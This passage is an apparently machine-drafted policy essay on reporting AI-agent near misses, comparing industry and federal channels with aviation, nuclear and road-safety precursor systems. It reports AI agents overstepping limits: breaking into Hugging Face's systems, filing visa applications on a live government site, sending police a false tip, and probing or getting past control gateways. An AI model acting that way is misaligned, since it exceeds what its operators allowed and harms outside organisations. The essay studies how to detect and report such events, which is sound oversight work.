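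The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA had NASA, which has no power over airlines or pilots, receive the reports. Wei and Heim attribute much of the trust in the programme to this choice and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

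A report passes through these steps:

1. A pilot or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of what happened, with a name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the account and may call the reporter to fill gaps. If they find an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA and others without naming the reporter.
3. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter. Its analysts then remove names and other identifying details from the account.
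4. NASA adds accounts to a public database and discusses some in a monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*, which anyone can read.

The reporter keeps the strip as proof of filing. If the FAA learns of the same event from another source, such as a radar recording, the reporter can use the strip to claim limited immunity.

The protection has two parts. Federal regulations bar the FAA from using the report itself to punish anyone, except where the report concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA also waives the fine or suspension for a violation that it discovers independently, if all of these conditions hold:

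- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The FAA can still record that a violation took place. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the responsible authorities with the names left in. The immunity therefore protects people who made an honest mistake that did little or no damage.

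Wei and Heim count more than two million reports since 1975, an average of over 40,000 a year. Reporting is voluntary, so the totals do not measure how often mistakes happen.

A US railway version of the programme did much worse. NASA also receives its reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A neutral recipient was evidently not enough to persuade most companies to join.

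AI differs from aviation in ways that could produce the same result. ASRS mostly protects individuals, while the AI channels proposed so far mainly take reports from companies. Wei and Heim add that the FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. They also note that competition may make AI developers less willing to share.

Immunity also gives an organisation less reason to report if it expects nobody to find out. A reader of the CircleID article by Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who reported his own airspace violation, points out in a comment that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without any report. A pilot who files a report is therefore protected from a penalty that might well come anyway. When a gateway blocks an agent, only the company knows, so a promise of immunity gives it little reason to report the incident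 unless someone else can inspect its logs.

### What American hospitals can keep out of court

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals a protection that the FAA could not offer pilots by itself. A hospital can send its analysis of an error or near miss to a patient safety organisation, a body on a federal list that collects and studies such reports. The analysis is then privileged, which means that, with narrow exceptions, neither a patient's lawyer nor a disciplinary board can obtain it or use it as evidence.

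The privilege does not cover the original records. A patient's lawyer can still obtain the medical chart, even if the hospital sent a copy to the patient safety organisation. Hospitals cannot use the Act to avoid filing reports that state law requires. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court held that the Act did not protect incident records that state law required hospitals to keep.

Lawmakers could divide AI records in the same way. An agent's logs would remain available as evidence, while the company's analysis of why the event happened and how bad it could have been would be privileged. This would protect candid analysis without letting a company hide facts by reporting them. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery, although stated intentions are weaker evidence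 than actual behavior.

### The Frontier Model Forum's private exchange

Only one of the voluntary exchanges between AI companies described here was clearly operating by late 2026, and it is private. In March 2025, the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body of frontier developers, agreed to share some safety information with one another. The FMF's May 2026 issue brief lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants in the pilot.

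The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities and flaws**, such as ways to bypass a model's safeguards or corrupt its training data.
- **Threats**, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as an ability to help with chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, they can use another company's report to build a test or improve a safeguard, but not to plan a competing product.

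The agreement has no separate category for near misses. A new way for an agent to get past a gateway would probably count as a vulnerability. An ordinary blocked attempt fits less well, because the agreement's examples of vulnerabilities and threats mostly concern attackers. Members might share such an attempt as evidence of autonomy, but the categories do not make clear when they should.

The Future of Life Institute wrote in November 2025 that details of how members implemented and used the agreement were unclear. In its brief six months later, the FMF reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies but gave no figures or examples. The FMF planned to admit other frontier developers and explore sharing with governments. It said in its slides for NIST's May workshop that it has no role in mandatory incident reporting.

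### The SAFE draft

A second group of companies published a more open proposal after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip maker Nvidia announced in July 2026, wants to create a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented the draft proposal for public comment on 4 August. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft.

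According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would agree to report an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- continues to probe a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised

They would also report "certain near misses". The first two events on the list involve actual access or a breach, while the third can happen without any harm. An agent that repeatedly tries and fails to log in to a real company's server would qualify if it kept trying after its operator became suspicious.

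The draft makes intent irrelevant, so a member must report even if it thought the target was part of a simulation. Taken literally, SAFE would also cover an agent that an attacker had hijacked, a case the US agencies exclude from their definition of a control incident. Members would have to keep prompts, records of the agent's steps and tool calls, and details of the identities, permissions and credentials it used.

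Cybersecurity Dive and Axios report these deadlines:

| Action | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible, and within 72 hours for customers whose data was credibly exposed |
| Send SAFE a first confidential report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

SAFE's analysts would look for recurring failures and recommend controls. The Linux Foundation proposes reviews of the whole system around a model, including its tools, monitoring, human operators and suppliers. It also suggests that SAFE could publish tests and detection rules for others to use.

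Such an exchange may help most with near misses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that existing channels for software vulnerabilities suit agents poorly because there is often no flaw to patch. He says that if an agent probes a boundary and fails, other companies never hear about it.

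SAFE only partly resembles ASRS, the system its supporters compare it to. ASRS relies on people's own accounts, while SAFE's members would have to preserve detailed logs. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the software around an agent is like an aircraft's flight recorder, but flight recorders mainly serve accident investigators. SAFE would handle serious intrusions as well as near misses. It would also ask companies to publish some reports within 30 days, whereas ASRS never publishes the reporter's name.

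The draft offers no safe harbour, a rule that limits penalties or liability for those who report. Its backers expect companies to take part anyway, because cybersecurity teams already share information about attacks. But those teams are usually describing attacks on their own company by outsiders, while a SAFE report would often describe what the company's own agent did to someone else, which is much more likely to get the company sued.

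No single company or part of the industry would control SAFE, and governments could join only as "non-controlling observers". In his CircleID article, Accascina objects that this leaves out the kind of recipient that made ASRS work, a public body with neither enforcement powers nor a commercial stake. He would keep individual reports confidential and publish the lessons by default, with narrow and time-limited exceptions. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but could not decide alone whether publication was safe.

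SAFE was still a draft in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation for open-source software, ran the alliance and was vetting hundreds of applicants. Microsoft had joined, but Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not. An exchange without those four would not cover near misses at most of the leading developers.

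### The federal process

The US government began to build its own reporting channel in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had disclosed that a model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm.

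Days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. NIST, the NSA and CISA issued their joint guidance the next day. The task force covers incidents with advanced models in general, including jailbreaks, while the guidance focuses on agents that exceed their instructions.

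The task force told companies they "must" disclose, but the guidance asks them to share near misses voluntarily. Hoefer does not describe any new law behind the demand. In early November, Michael's assignment was still to design the process, and companies did not yet have a single agreed federal recipient for all reports.

Of the agencies involved, NIST is the most like NASA, because it sets standards but does not enforce them. But the NSA, which would also receive reports, is an intelligence agency. To be frank with either agency, a company would need to know whether a prosecutor or regulator could later obtain its report.

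NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend that companies set up channels for reports from outsiders affected by their agents. An outsider may notice an agent's failed login before the developer does, so such a channel could bring in near misses that internal monitoring didn't catch.

According to MeriTalk, NIST will study what information AI incident reports need and set up a community of interest to exchange lessons. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that participants in the May workshop wanted common reporting formats and consistent terms. Without coordination, reporting requirements can multiply. Wei and Heim note that in US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies together had at least 45 requirements, some of which overlapped.

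### Legal reasons not to report

#### Lawsuits

A candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that these details could be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to another developer. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery.

Suppose a company reports in March that its gateway stopped an agent from using a customer's access key. In September, another agent gets past the gateway and copies the customer's files. The customer's lawyers could use the March report to argue that the company knew of the danger and did too little. Without that report, the lawyers would have had to find the earlier attempt in millions of lines of logs and show that someone noticed it.

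Involving lawyers does not reliably keep a report secret. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had overseen the report, but the court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons anyway. Secrecy is even harder to claim when a company sends its analysis to rivals or an exchange.

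Wei and Heim warn that some companies respond to this risk by keeping fewer records. That would defeat the evidence rules in SAFE and the federal guidance, since investigators cannot reconstruct an agent's actions without logs.

The Federal Rules of Evidence offer a company some protection. A plaintiff generally cannot use a later repair to prove negligence, so fixing the gateway in April does not count as an admission of negligence in March. But many courts do not extend this protection to a report explaining why the company needed the repair.

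#### Competition law

Competition law restricts exchanges between rivals that could help them coordinate prices, output or commercial plans. Describing a faulty gateway carries little legal risk. A report that reveals an unreleased model's abilities and launch date is riskier, and an agreement among rivals to postpone their launches until they had all fixed the fault would be riskier still.

The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar concern in 2014. They said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break competition law, because such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. Most of a near-miss report would be technical too, but the statement predates AI agents and is not an exemption. The FMF says it built its legal arrangements to comply with competition law. Its narrow categories and list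 of permitted uses serve that purpose as well as safety. Any exchange could reduce the risk further by leaving out launch dates and having its own staff combine the reports before rivals see them.

#### Duties to investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must not mislead investors about important facts. This rule became a more immediate concern for AI developers in October 2026, when Anthropic filed for a public offering.

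Google's experience shows how a near miss can become a securities case. In 2018, Google found a software bug that could have exposed private data from hundreds of thousands of profiles on its Google+ network. It found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators, and Google did not tell the public until a newspaper was about to report it. Shareholders sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, arguing that it had described such problems as possible when one had already occurred. An appeals court revived part of the case in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

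The case gives companies reasons both to report and to avoid writing candid memos. It also suggests that a developer should compare its near-miss reports with what it tells investors. A prospectus that describes an agent's escape as a hypothetical risk could mislead them if the developer has just reported such an escape to SAFE.

US-listed companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A single blocked request would rarely be material.

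#### What existing laws protect

Two US laws protect some of the companies that share cybersecurity information, but neither fits AI near misses well. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits companies' liability for sharing signs of cyber threats and ways to defend against them, and exempts that sharing from federal competition law. The Act might cover a report about an attacker's hidden instructions, but whether it covers a company's account of its own agent's misbehaviour is less clear. The Act's original term ended in September 2025 and Congress then extended it only temporarily, so companies could not rely on it in long-term plans.

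The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives stronger protection to reports made to CISA by barring courts from admitting them as evidence. But its definition of a cyber incident excludes events that threatened a system without compromising it, so it leaves out most near misses. The protection also does not cover the company's original logs.

In California, the public cannot use records requests to obtain reports that developers file under SB 53. This protection does not cover near misses that fall outside the law, and it does not stop a court from ordering a company to produce documents.

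A federal agency can promise not to punish a company based on its report, but it cannot by itself stop a private plaintiff from demanding the company's copy. Shielding that copy would probably require legislation, as it did for hospitals.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, recommends that regulators protect companies from liability arising from their participation in reporting. For a voluntary system, it suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. The deposit would give companies a reason to keep reporting without a legal duty, but only after they had agreed to pay it.

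### Should near-miss reports be mandatory?

In September 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, argued for compulsory reports in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara. According to the paper, the public learned about that year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had broken into, and developers that chose to disclose. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but these had not reliably brought the incidents to light.

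Kara uses the Hugging Face break-in as the main example. California said the incident fell below the state's threshold. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

Kara recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those in training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious ones, and rules would specify which data developers must keep. Kara also wants governments to test safe harbours that reward candid, early reports.

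The FMF's brief takes the opposite view on near misses, considering voluntary channels "generally better suited" to them. It argues that a broad legal duty would produce so many reports that officials could miss the serious ones, and that companies would interpret vague definitions differently, so nobody could compare the results. Companies would also say less in voluntary exchanges if what they said could trigger a legal duty. The FMF also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports when engineers have not yet found the cause.

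The FMF's members would have to carry out any new duty, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Most of the argument still holds against a rule covering everything that "could have" caused harm, but it is much weaker against a short list of observable events, which would address both the volume and the vagueness.

A rule could also treat common and rare events differently. Assume again that an agent attempts an outside connection in one run in 100 and that the gateway misses one attempt in 100. A million runs would produce 10,000 attempts, far too many for individual reports. But a regulator could ask for a count of the 9,900 attempts that the gateway blocked and individual reports on the 100 that got past it, whether or not they did harm.

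Voluntary systems have a mixed record. ASRS has collected millions of reports, but few railway companies joined the equivalent system for rail. The FMF includes the leading developers but publishes little about what they share, and SAFE lacks several of those developers. The evidence for mandatory reporting mostly concerns incidents that caused harm. A study cited by Wei and Heim found that laws requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The researcher suggested that the requirement may have deterred unsafe practices. Nobody has shown a similar effect for near misses at AI companies.

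Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, drew on other industries to argue for combining reporting methods. For near misses, governments could compromise by requiring companies to report a few clearly defined events and leaving the rest to voluntary exchanges. Mandatory reports and legal protection already coexist in medicine, where hospitals must tell state officials about severe incidents but can keep their analysis privileged. Even when reports are mandatory, officials depend on a company's engineers to explain frankly what happened.

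A mandate would do little without a way to check compliance. If companies alone can see their blocked requests, the one that monitors its agents most carefully will report the most and may look the least safe. Deadlines that start at detection have a similar weakness. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. Such a deadline would not cover the two months in which nobody noticed the tip, so a rule would also need to require companies to search their logs regularly.

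A safe harbour for near misses should be easier to grant than one for accidents, because no injured person would lose a claim. It may still be unpopular after a year of break-ins by AI agents, which is a reason to start with a limited trial, as Kara suggests. Under conditions modelled on the FAA's, a developer could avoid penalties if it reported promptly, had not deliberately switched off a safeguard and had caused no harm. It would lose the protection if it had already reported the same gap and left it open.

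## How other industries turned near misses into observable events

"That was close" is a poor definition of what to report, in voluntary and compulsory systems alike, because engineers disagree about what counts as close. Aviation, nuclear power and road engineering each record something more definite.

### Near mid-air collisions

The FAA's *Safety, Accident, and Hazard Reports* (2015) gives two ways for an event to count as a near mid-air collision:

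- Two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other, which creates a possibility of collision.
- A pilot or another member of the flight crew reports that a collision hazard existed.

Investigators can check the distance against radar data without relying on anyone's opinion. But distance is an imperfect measure of danger. Two jets on crossing paths may be in more danger at 600 feet than two light aircraft flying side by side at 400 feet. The second rule lets a crew report the encounter between the jets.

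The flight crew decides whether a near midair collision occurred. The FAA tells crews to report one with the words "I wish to report a near midair collision," and controllers will not treat a casual remark as a report. The fixed phrase means that the crew's subjective judgement leaves a clear record.

The drawback is that crews differ in what they report. The Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Safety* explains that the FAA counts any pilot report of a near midair collision as a near miss, whatever the actual distance, and then tries to grade the hazard. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics publishes the definitions of the grades. The counts below come from a government table, *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*.

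| Grade | Meaning | Reports in 1985 | Reports in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Chance, not a pilot's action, prevented a collision; any separation under 100 feet counts | 180 | 37 |
| Potential | The aircraft would probably have collided if neither pilot had acted; usually under 500 feet | 423 | 93 |
| No hazard | Direction and altitude made a collision improbable whatever the pilots did | 133 | 50 |
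| Unclassified | Investigators could not determine the hazard | 22 | 31 |
| Total | | 758 | 211 |

Almost a quarter of the reports from 2001, 50 in all, turned out to involve no hazard. Without grades, they would have counted the same as the 37 in which only luck prevented a collision. The FAA can accept doubtful reports because it grades them afterwards. The top grade also distinguishes collisions avoided only by luck from those prevented by a safeguard, which none of the AI definitions compared earlier does.

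The grades help interpret the 72% fall in reports. If pilots had merely stopped reporting trivial cases, the share graded "no hazard" should have fallen, but it rose from 18% to 24%, and critical reports fell by 79%. Flying probably did become safer in this respect, partly because large US airliners had to carry collision-avoidance equipment from the early 1990s. The figures can't rule out that pilots also became less willing to report serious cases. The FAA says it will pursue enforcement if its investigation of a near mid-air collision reveals a violation, so reporting one to the FAA is riskier for a pilot than reporting it to NASA.

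Even numerical definitions of the same event can differ. According to SKYbrary's *NMAC* (2022), the technical standard for collision-avoidance equipment defines a near mid-air collision as aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. An aircraft that passes 300 feet directly above another is within the FAA's distance but outside the equipment standard's. Adding counts from the two definitions would therefore combine different kinds of events under one name.

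### Serious incidents in Annex 13

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the standard for accident investigation in Annex 13. Annex 13 requires countries to investigate accidents and also "serious incidents" involving aircraft above 2,250 kg. A serious incident has "circumstances indicating that there was a high probability of an accident". ICAO adds that the two differ only in their result.

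"High probability" has no number attached, so ICAO supplements the general test with a list of examples. A British version, *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), has 16, including:

- a near collision that required an avoidance manoeuvre, or in which one would have been appropriate
- a take-off from a closed or occupied runway
- a fire in the cabin, even if the crew put it out
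- an event that required the flight crew to use emergency oxygen
- a fuel level low enough for the pilot to have to declare an emergency

#### What the list adds

Most items on the list are facts. A mechanic can report a fire without knowing anything about accident probabilities, and an investigator can later check whether the airline failed to report one. If the general test were the only criterion, the airline would have to estimate the probability of an accident before deciding whether to report, and an airline that wanted to avoid an investigation might underestimate it.

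#### What the list misses

ICAO and national authorities have always described the list as a guide. EU (2010) legislation, for example, says that its version is not exhaustive. According to *Serious incident classification*, presented at an ICAO workshop (Godley, 2020), some countries nevertheless treated the examples as a complete checklist. They used an event's absence from the list as a reason not to investigate it. ICAO found that countries were investigating fewer serious incidents than it had expected.

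A list also leaves out context. Godley, then a director at Australia's accident investigator, pointed out that some listed events are often not serious. For example, if one of two pilots falls ill, the other can usually land the aircraft.

Countries also word their lists differently. In Switzerland, SUST's *Definition of a serious incident* includes "engine failures" without qualification. But Australian investigators would normally class the failure of one engine on a twin-engined jet at cruising height as an ordinary incident, because the crew can divert and land.

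#### The question ICAO added in 2020

ICAO responded with a more structured test, which the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022) explains. An investigator first asks whether the incident could credibly have escalated into an accident. If so, the investigator looks at the defences that remained between the incident and an accident.

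| | Effective defences remained | Few or no defences remained |
|---|---|---|
| **An accident was credible** | Incident | Serious incident |
| **No accident was credible** | Incident | Incident |

Defences include the crew's training, air traffic control, warning systems and spare equipment. The investigator counts the defences that worked and any still in reserve, but not those that failed. Defences are effective if several would have had to fail together by coincidence for an accident to happen. They are limited if only luck prevented the accident.

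Suppose two aircraft are on a collision course. If the pilots of both follow instructions from their collision-avoidance equipment, the defences were probably effective and the event is an incident. If the aircraft pass within 100 feet of each other and the controller notices only then, it is a serious incident.

"Credible" means that the bureau asks for a realistic outcome rather than the worst conceivable one, since someone with enough imagination can turn any event into a catastrophe. The OECD's phrase "could plausibly lead to" is less helpful because it has no procedure for choosing the outcome or counting the remaining defences.

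Classifying an event still requires judgement. If one engine of a small twin-propeller aircraft fails during take-off, the bureau says the defences could be limited or effective, depending on the pilot, the response and the space available to land. Godley also warned that investigators will often need to question the crew or airline before classifying an event.

Australia uses the list to determine what airlines must report, and investigators then apply the test to decide which reports describe serious incidents. Airlines must also report unlisted events that suggest a high probability of an accident. Most reporters therefore only have to recognise that a listed event happened, while a few specialists who see everyone's reports make the harder judgement. Hong Kong's investigator, the AAIA, also applies the remaining-defences test itself.

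### Nuclear precursors

In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and part of the reactor core melted. Reviewers before and after that accident urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study operating experience more systematically. The NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how close each event came to damaging a reactor core.

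#### The formula

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out two calculations. The first is for an event that disturbs the reactor, such as an automatic shutdown or a loss of power from the grid. The NRC calls such an event an initiating event, and calculates the conditional core damage probability (CCDP):

CCDP = P(core damage | the initiating event and the equipment failures that occurred)

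The vertical bar means "given". Analysts use a computer model of the plant that contains the sequences of further failures that could lead to core damage. They multiply the probabilities along each sequence and, in simplified terms, add up the results.

Analysts treat equipment that failed during the event as failed, but they assume equipment that worked still had its ordinary chance of failing. This addresses the mistake Dillon and Tinsley found in their experiments, where people took a good outcome as a sign that there had been little danger.

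The second calculation is for a fault that lay undiscovered without disturbing the reactor, such as a broken backup generator. It gives the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) over the period of the fault. If the annual rate of core damage is λ₀ normally and λ₁ with the fault, and the fault lasts for a fraction T of a year, then approximately:

ΔCDP ≈ (λ₁ − λ₀) × T

Suppose the normal rate is one in 100,000 a year and a broken generator raises it to five in 100,000. If nobody notices for 94 days, the added risk is 4 × 10⁻⁵ × 94/365, or about one in 100,000. If a test reveals the fault after nine days, the added risk is just under one in a million. The same broken part can therefore add ten times as much risk at a plant that tests less often.

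#### The thresholds

| Probability of core damage, or increase in it | NRC's term |
|---|---|
| At least one in a million (10⁻⁶) | Precursor |
| At least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | Important precursor |
| At least one in 1,000 (10⁻³) | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress |

For initiating events, the NRC sets the lowest threshold at one in a million or the CCDP of an unrecoverable loss of the plant's main cooling functions, whichever is higher. This keeps routine shutdowns out of the count.

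It also makes counts harder to compare between plants. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant burned for 41 minutes and led to an automatic shutdown. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the event a CCDP of 6 × 10⁻⁶, which was below Waterford's own threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so it did not count as a precursor. A loss of grid power at South Texas 1 in July had a lower CCDP, 4 × 10⁻⁶, but did count.

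#### A worked case: Duane Arnold, 2020

On 10 August 2020, a windstorm hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa with gusts that probably reached 130 miles per hour. The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) reconstructs the event:

1. At 12:35, a disturbance on the grid caused both emergency generators to start.
2. At 12:49, the plant lost all power from the grid. The reactor shut down automatically and the generators took over.
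3. About ten hours later, storm debris clogged a strainer in the cooling water supply to one generator. Operators opened a bypass and the generator kept running.
4. Grid power returned to the safety systems about 25 hours after the plant had lost it.

In 2020, an event at a nuclear plant had a conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of 8 × 10⁻⁴, meaning a one in 1,250 chance of core damage given what had happened. It was the first precursor above one in 10,000 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had recorded since 2012. Nobody was hurt, the core was undamaged, and inspectors found only minor faults in how the company had acted.

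One sequence accounted for about 35% of that probability: both generators and both main emergency cooling systems fail, and operators cannot restore power within 30 minutes. The sequence's probability is the product of the probabilities of these failures. With invented values of 0.004 for the generators, 0.1 for the cooling systems and 0.7 for the failure to restore power, the product is 0.00028, or 35% of 8 × 10⁻⁴. The NRC's model has many more branches, but each sequence contributes to the total in the same way.

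The risk was high because Duane Arnold had only two safety-grade generators and no neighbouring reactor to draw power from. Portable pumps and generators, which US plants had to acquire after the Fukushima accident, reduced the CCDP by a factor of about ten. Without them, it would have been around one in 125 and the event would have been a significant precursor.

The exact figure depends on assumptions. Analysts had little data on portable equipment, so they assumed it would fail three times as often as permanent equipment. A review of early industry data had estimated that portable generators were three to ten times as likely as permanent ones to fail to start. Analysts also dropped a requirement in the standard model for grid power to return within 72 hours. They identified both choices as key uncertainties.

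The analysis was still useful to other plants. After studying eight of them, NRC staff listed three features that would significantly reduce the risk from a similar storm: a way to bypass clogged strainers, another source of cooling water for the generators, and extra generators that do not depend on the same water. The NRC sent these findings to every US nuclear plant in *Information Notice 2021-03* (2021).

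#### What the count conceals

The programme needs a steady supply of reports. In 2024, plants filed 165 event reports. Initial screening left 24 potential precursors, nine of which crossed the threshold. The NRC identified a tenth from an inspection finding on a fault for which the plant had filed no event report.

The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. With roughly 95 reactors in operation, that is about one per reactor every 13 years, so most plants had too few of their own to learn much from. No US commercial reactor suffered core damage in that decade, so a count of accidents would have been zero.

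Two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Preventing half of the other 72 would have reduced the total by only about 18%, so the NRC tracks the combined risk as well as the number of events.

AI developers do not have an equivalent model. Nuclear engineers know how a plant's pumps and wires connect, and they have decades of data on how often each part fails. Nobody has comparable data on how often an AI agent that gets past one control will get past the next, and the agent may adapt. Even a probability given to one significant figure would overstate what developers know.

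### Seconds from a collision on the road

Road engineers have a simpler task because they can film a junction and measure how close vehicles come to colliding. They call a near collision a traffic conflict, and there are two common ways to measure one.

**Time to collision** is the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

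If a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second, the time to collision is two seconds. Engineers usually record the lowest value during an encounter.

**Post-encroachment time** is the time between one road user leaving a point and another arriving there. If a turning car clears the middle of a junction and an oncoming car reaches the same spot 1.5 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 1.5 seconds. Engineers can measure it from video without predicting anyone's path. But it can miss a close call in which a driver brakes to a stop just short of the crossing point and then waits.

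Neither measure captures how bad a collision would have been. Suppose one car is 10 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres a second, while the cars in a second pair are 60 metres apart and closing at 30 metres a second. Both pairs have a time to collision of two seconds, so a list that recorded only that figure would not distinguish them. To avoid a crash by braking alone, the first driver has to slow by about 1.25 metres per second every second, which is gentle. The second has to slow by 7.5, close to the limit on a dry road. If the cars weighed the same and collided at those initial closing speeds, the second crash would release 36 times as much energy, because the energy of a collision rises with the square of the closing speed.

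#### Where to set the threshold

The best threshold depends on its purpose. Transoft Solutions' *Why Conflicts with Small Crash Likelihoods are Still Meaningful to Analyze* cites a study of two road tunnels in Singapore, in which Meng and colleagues considered vehicles to be in danger when the time to collision was below two seconds, but encounters with times of up to four seconds still helped to relate conflicts to crashes. It also cites Songchitruksa and Tarko's 2006 work on right-angle collisions, where a post-encroachment threshold as long as 6.5 seconds best fitted the number of crashes at each site. Transoft sells software for analysing conflicts, so it has an interest in showing that mild ones matter.

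A threshold of 6.5 seconds may work for statistical analysis because it gives the researcher many more events, though few drivers would call that a near miss. A researcher investigating individual encounters would choose a much shorter time.

*A systematic review of traffic conflict-based safety measures* found that researchers' thresholds varied with the type of road environment, the source of the data and the purpose of the study. Few studies tested the measures against crashes. Earlier tests had reached inconsistent results, and *Evaluation of Postencroachment Time as Surrogate* names inconsistent definitions of a conflict as one of the main reasons. AI developers would face the same problem if they each chose their own threshold.

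#### Do conflicts predict crashes?

Near misses do predict crashes to some extent, at least for particular kinds of crash. Songchitruksa and Tarko estimated right-angle crash rates from post-encroachment times at 12 sites. At seven of them, the estimate fell within the range suggested by the site's crash history. The estimates were imprecise because the researchers had observed each site only briefly. Simulations suggested that three to six weeks of observation would give about as much precision as four years of crash records.

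El-Basyouny and Sayed (2013) studied 51 junctions with traffic lights in British Columbia and found that those with more conflicts had significantly more collisions. This is encouraging, but busy junctions have more of both, so a study also has to show that conflicts help predict collisions after accounting for traffic volume.

A US government study by Gettman and colleagues (2008) made that comparison for 83 junctions, also in British Columbia. They simulated the traffic and counted conflicts, which explained about 41% of the variation in crashes across junctions. A conventional model based on traffic volume explained 68%. Filmed conflicts might explain more than simulated ones, because simulated drivers differ from real drivers and the simulation produced too few conflicts between crossing vehicles. For AI, the equivalent of traffic volume is the number of agent runs. A count of blocked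 attempts that only rises and falls with the number of runs would provide no information beyond that number.

Researchers have also followed individual drivers, recording 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes in a study of about 100 cars fitted with cameras and sensors. Guo and colleagues (2010) found that crashes and near-crashes were strongly related and saw no sign that they had different causes. But near-crash data tended to understate how much a factor such as inattention increased the risk of a crash.

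Conflict counts probably won't match crash counts exactly, partly because a recorded conflict is by definition an encounter that ended without a crash. At a junction where drivers see each other in good time, they may brake hard and produce many conflicts but few crashes. At a junction with a blocked view, they may not react at all, and either pass cleanly or collide. Counting evasive manoeuvres would make the junction with the blocked view look safer.

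### Heinrich's ratio

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention* that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers still draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many conclude that reducing the number of events at the bottom will reduce serious injuries in proportion.

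Heinrich's numbers are weak evidence. Nobody can check them, because his original records are not available. He also had to estimate the 300, since companies rarely recorded accidents that hurt nobody. His "major" injuries included many that were far from fatal, so the ratio gives little information about deaths.

The conclusion would not follow even if the numbers were right. Suppose a building site has 3,000 slips a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, and 30 failed crane lifts, each with a 1 in 100 chance.

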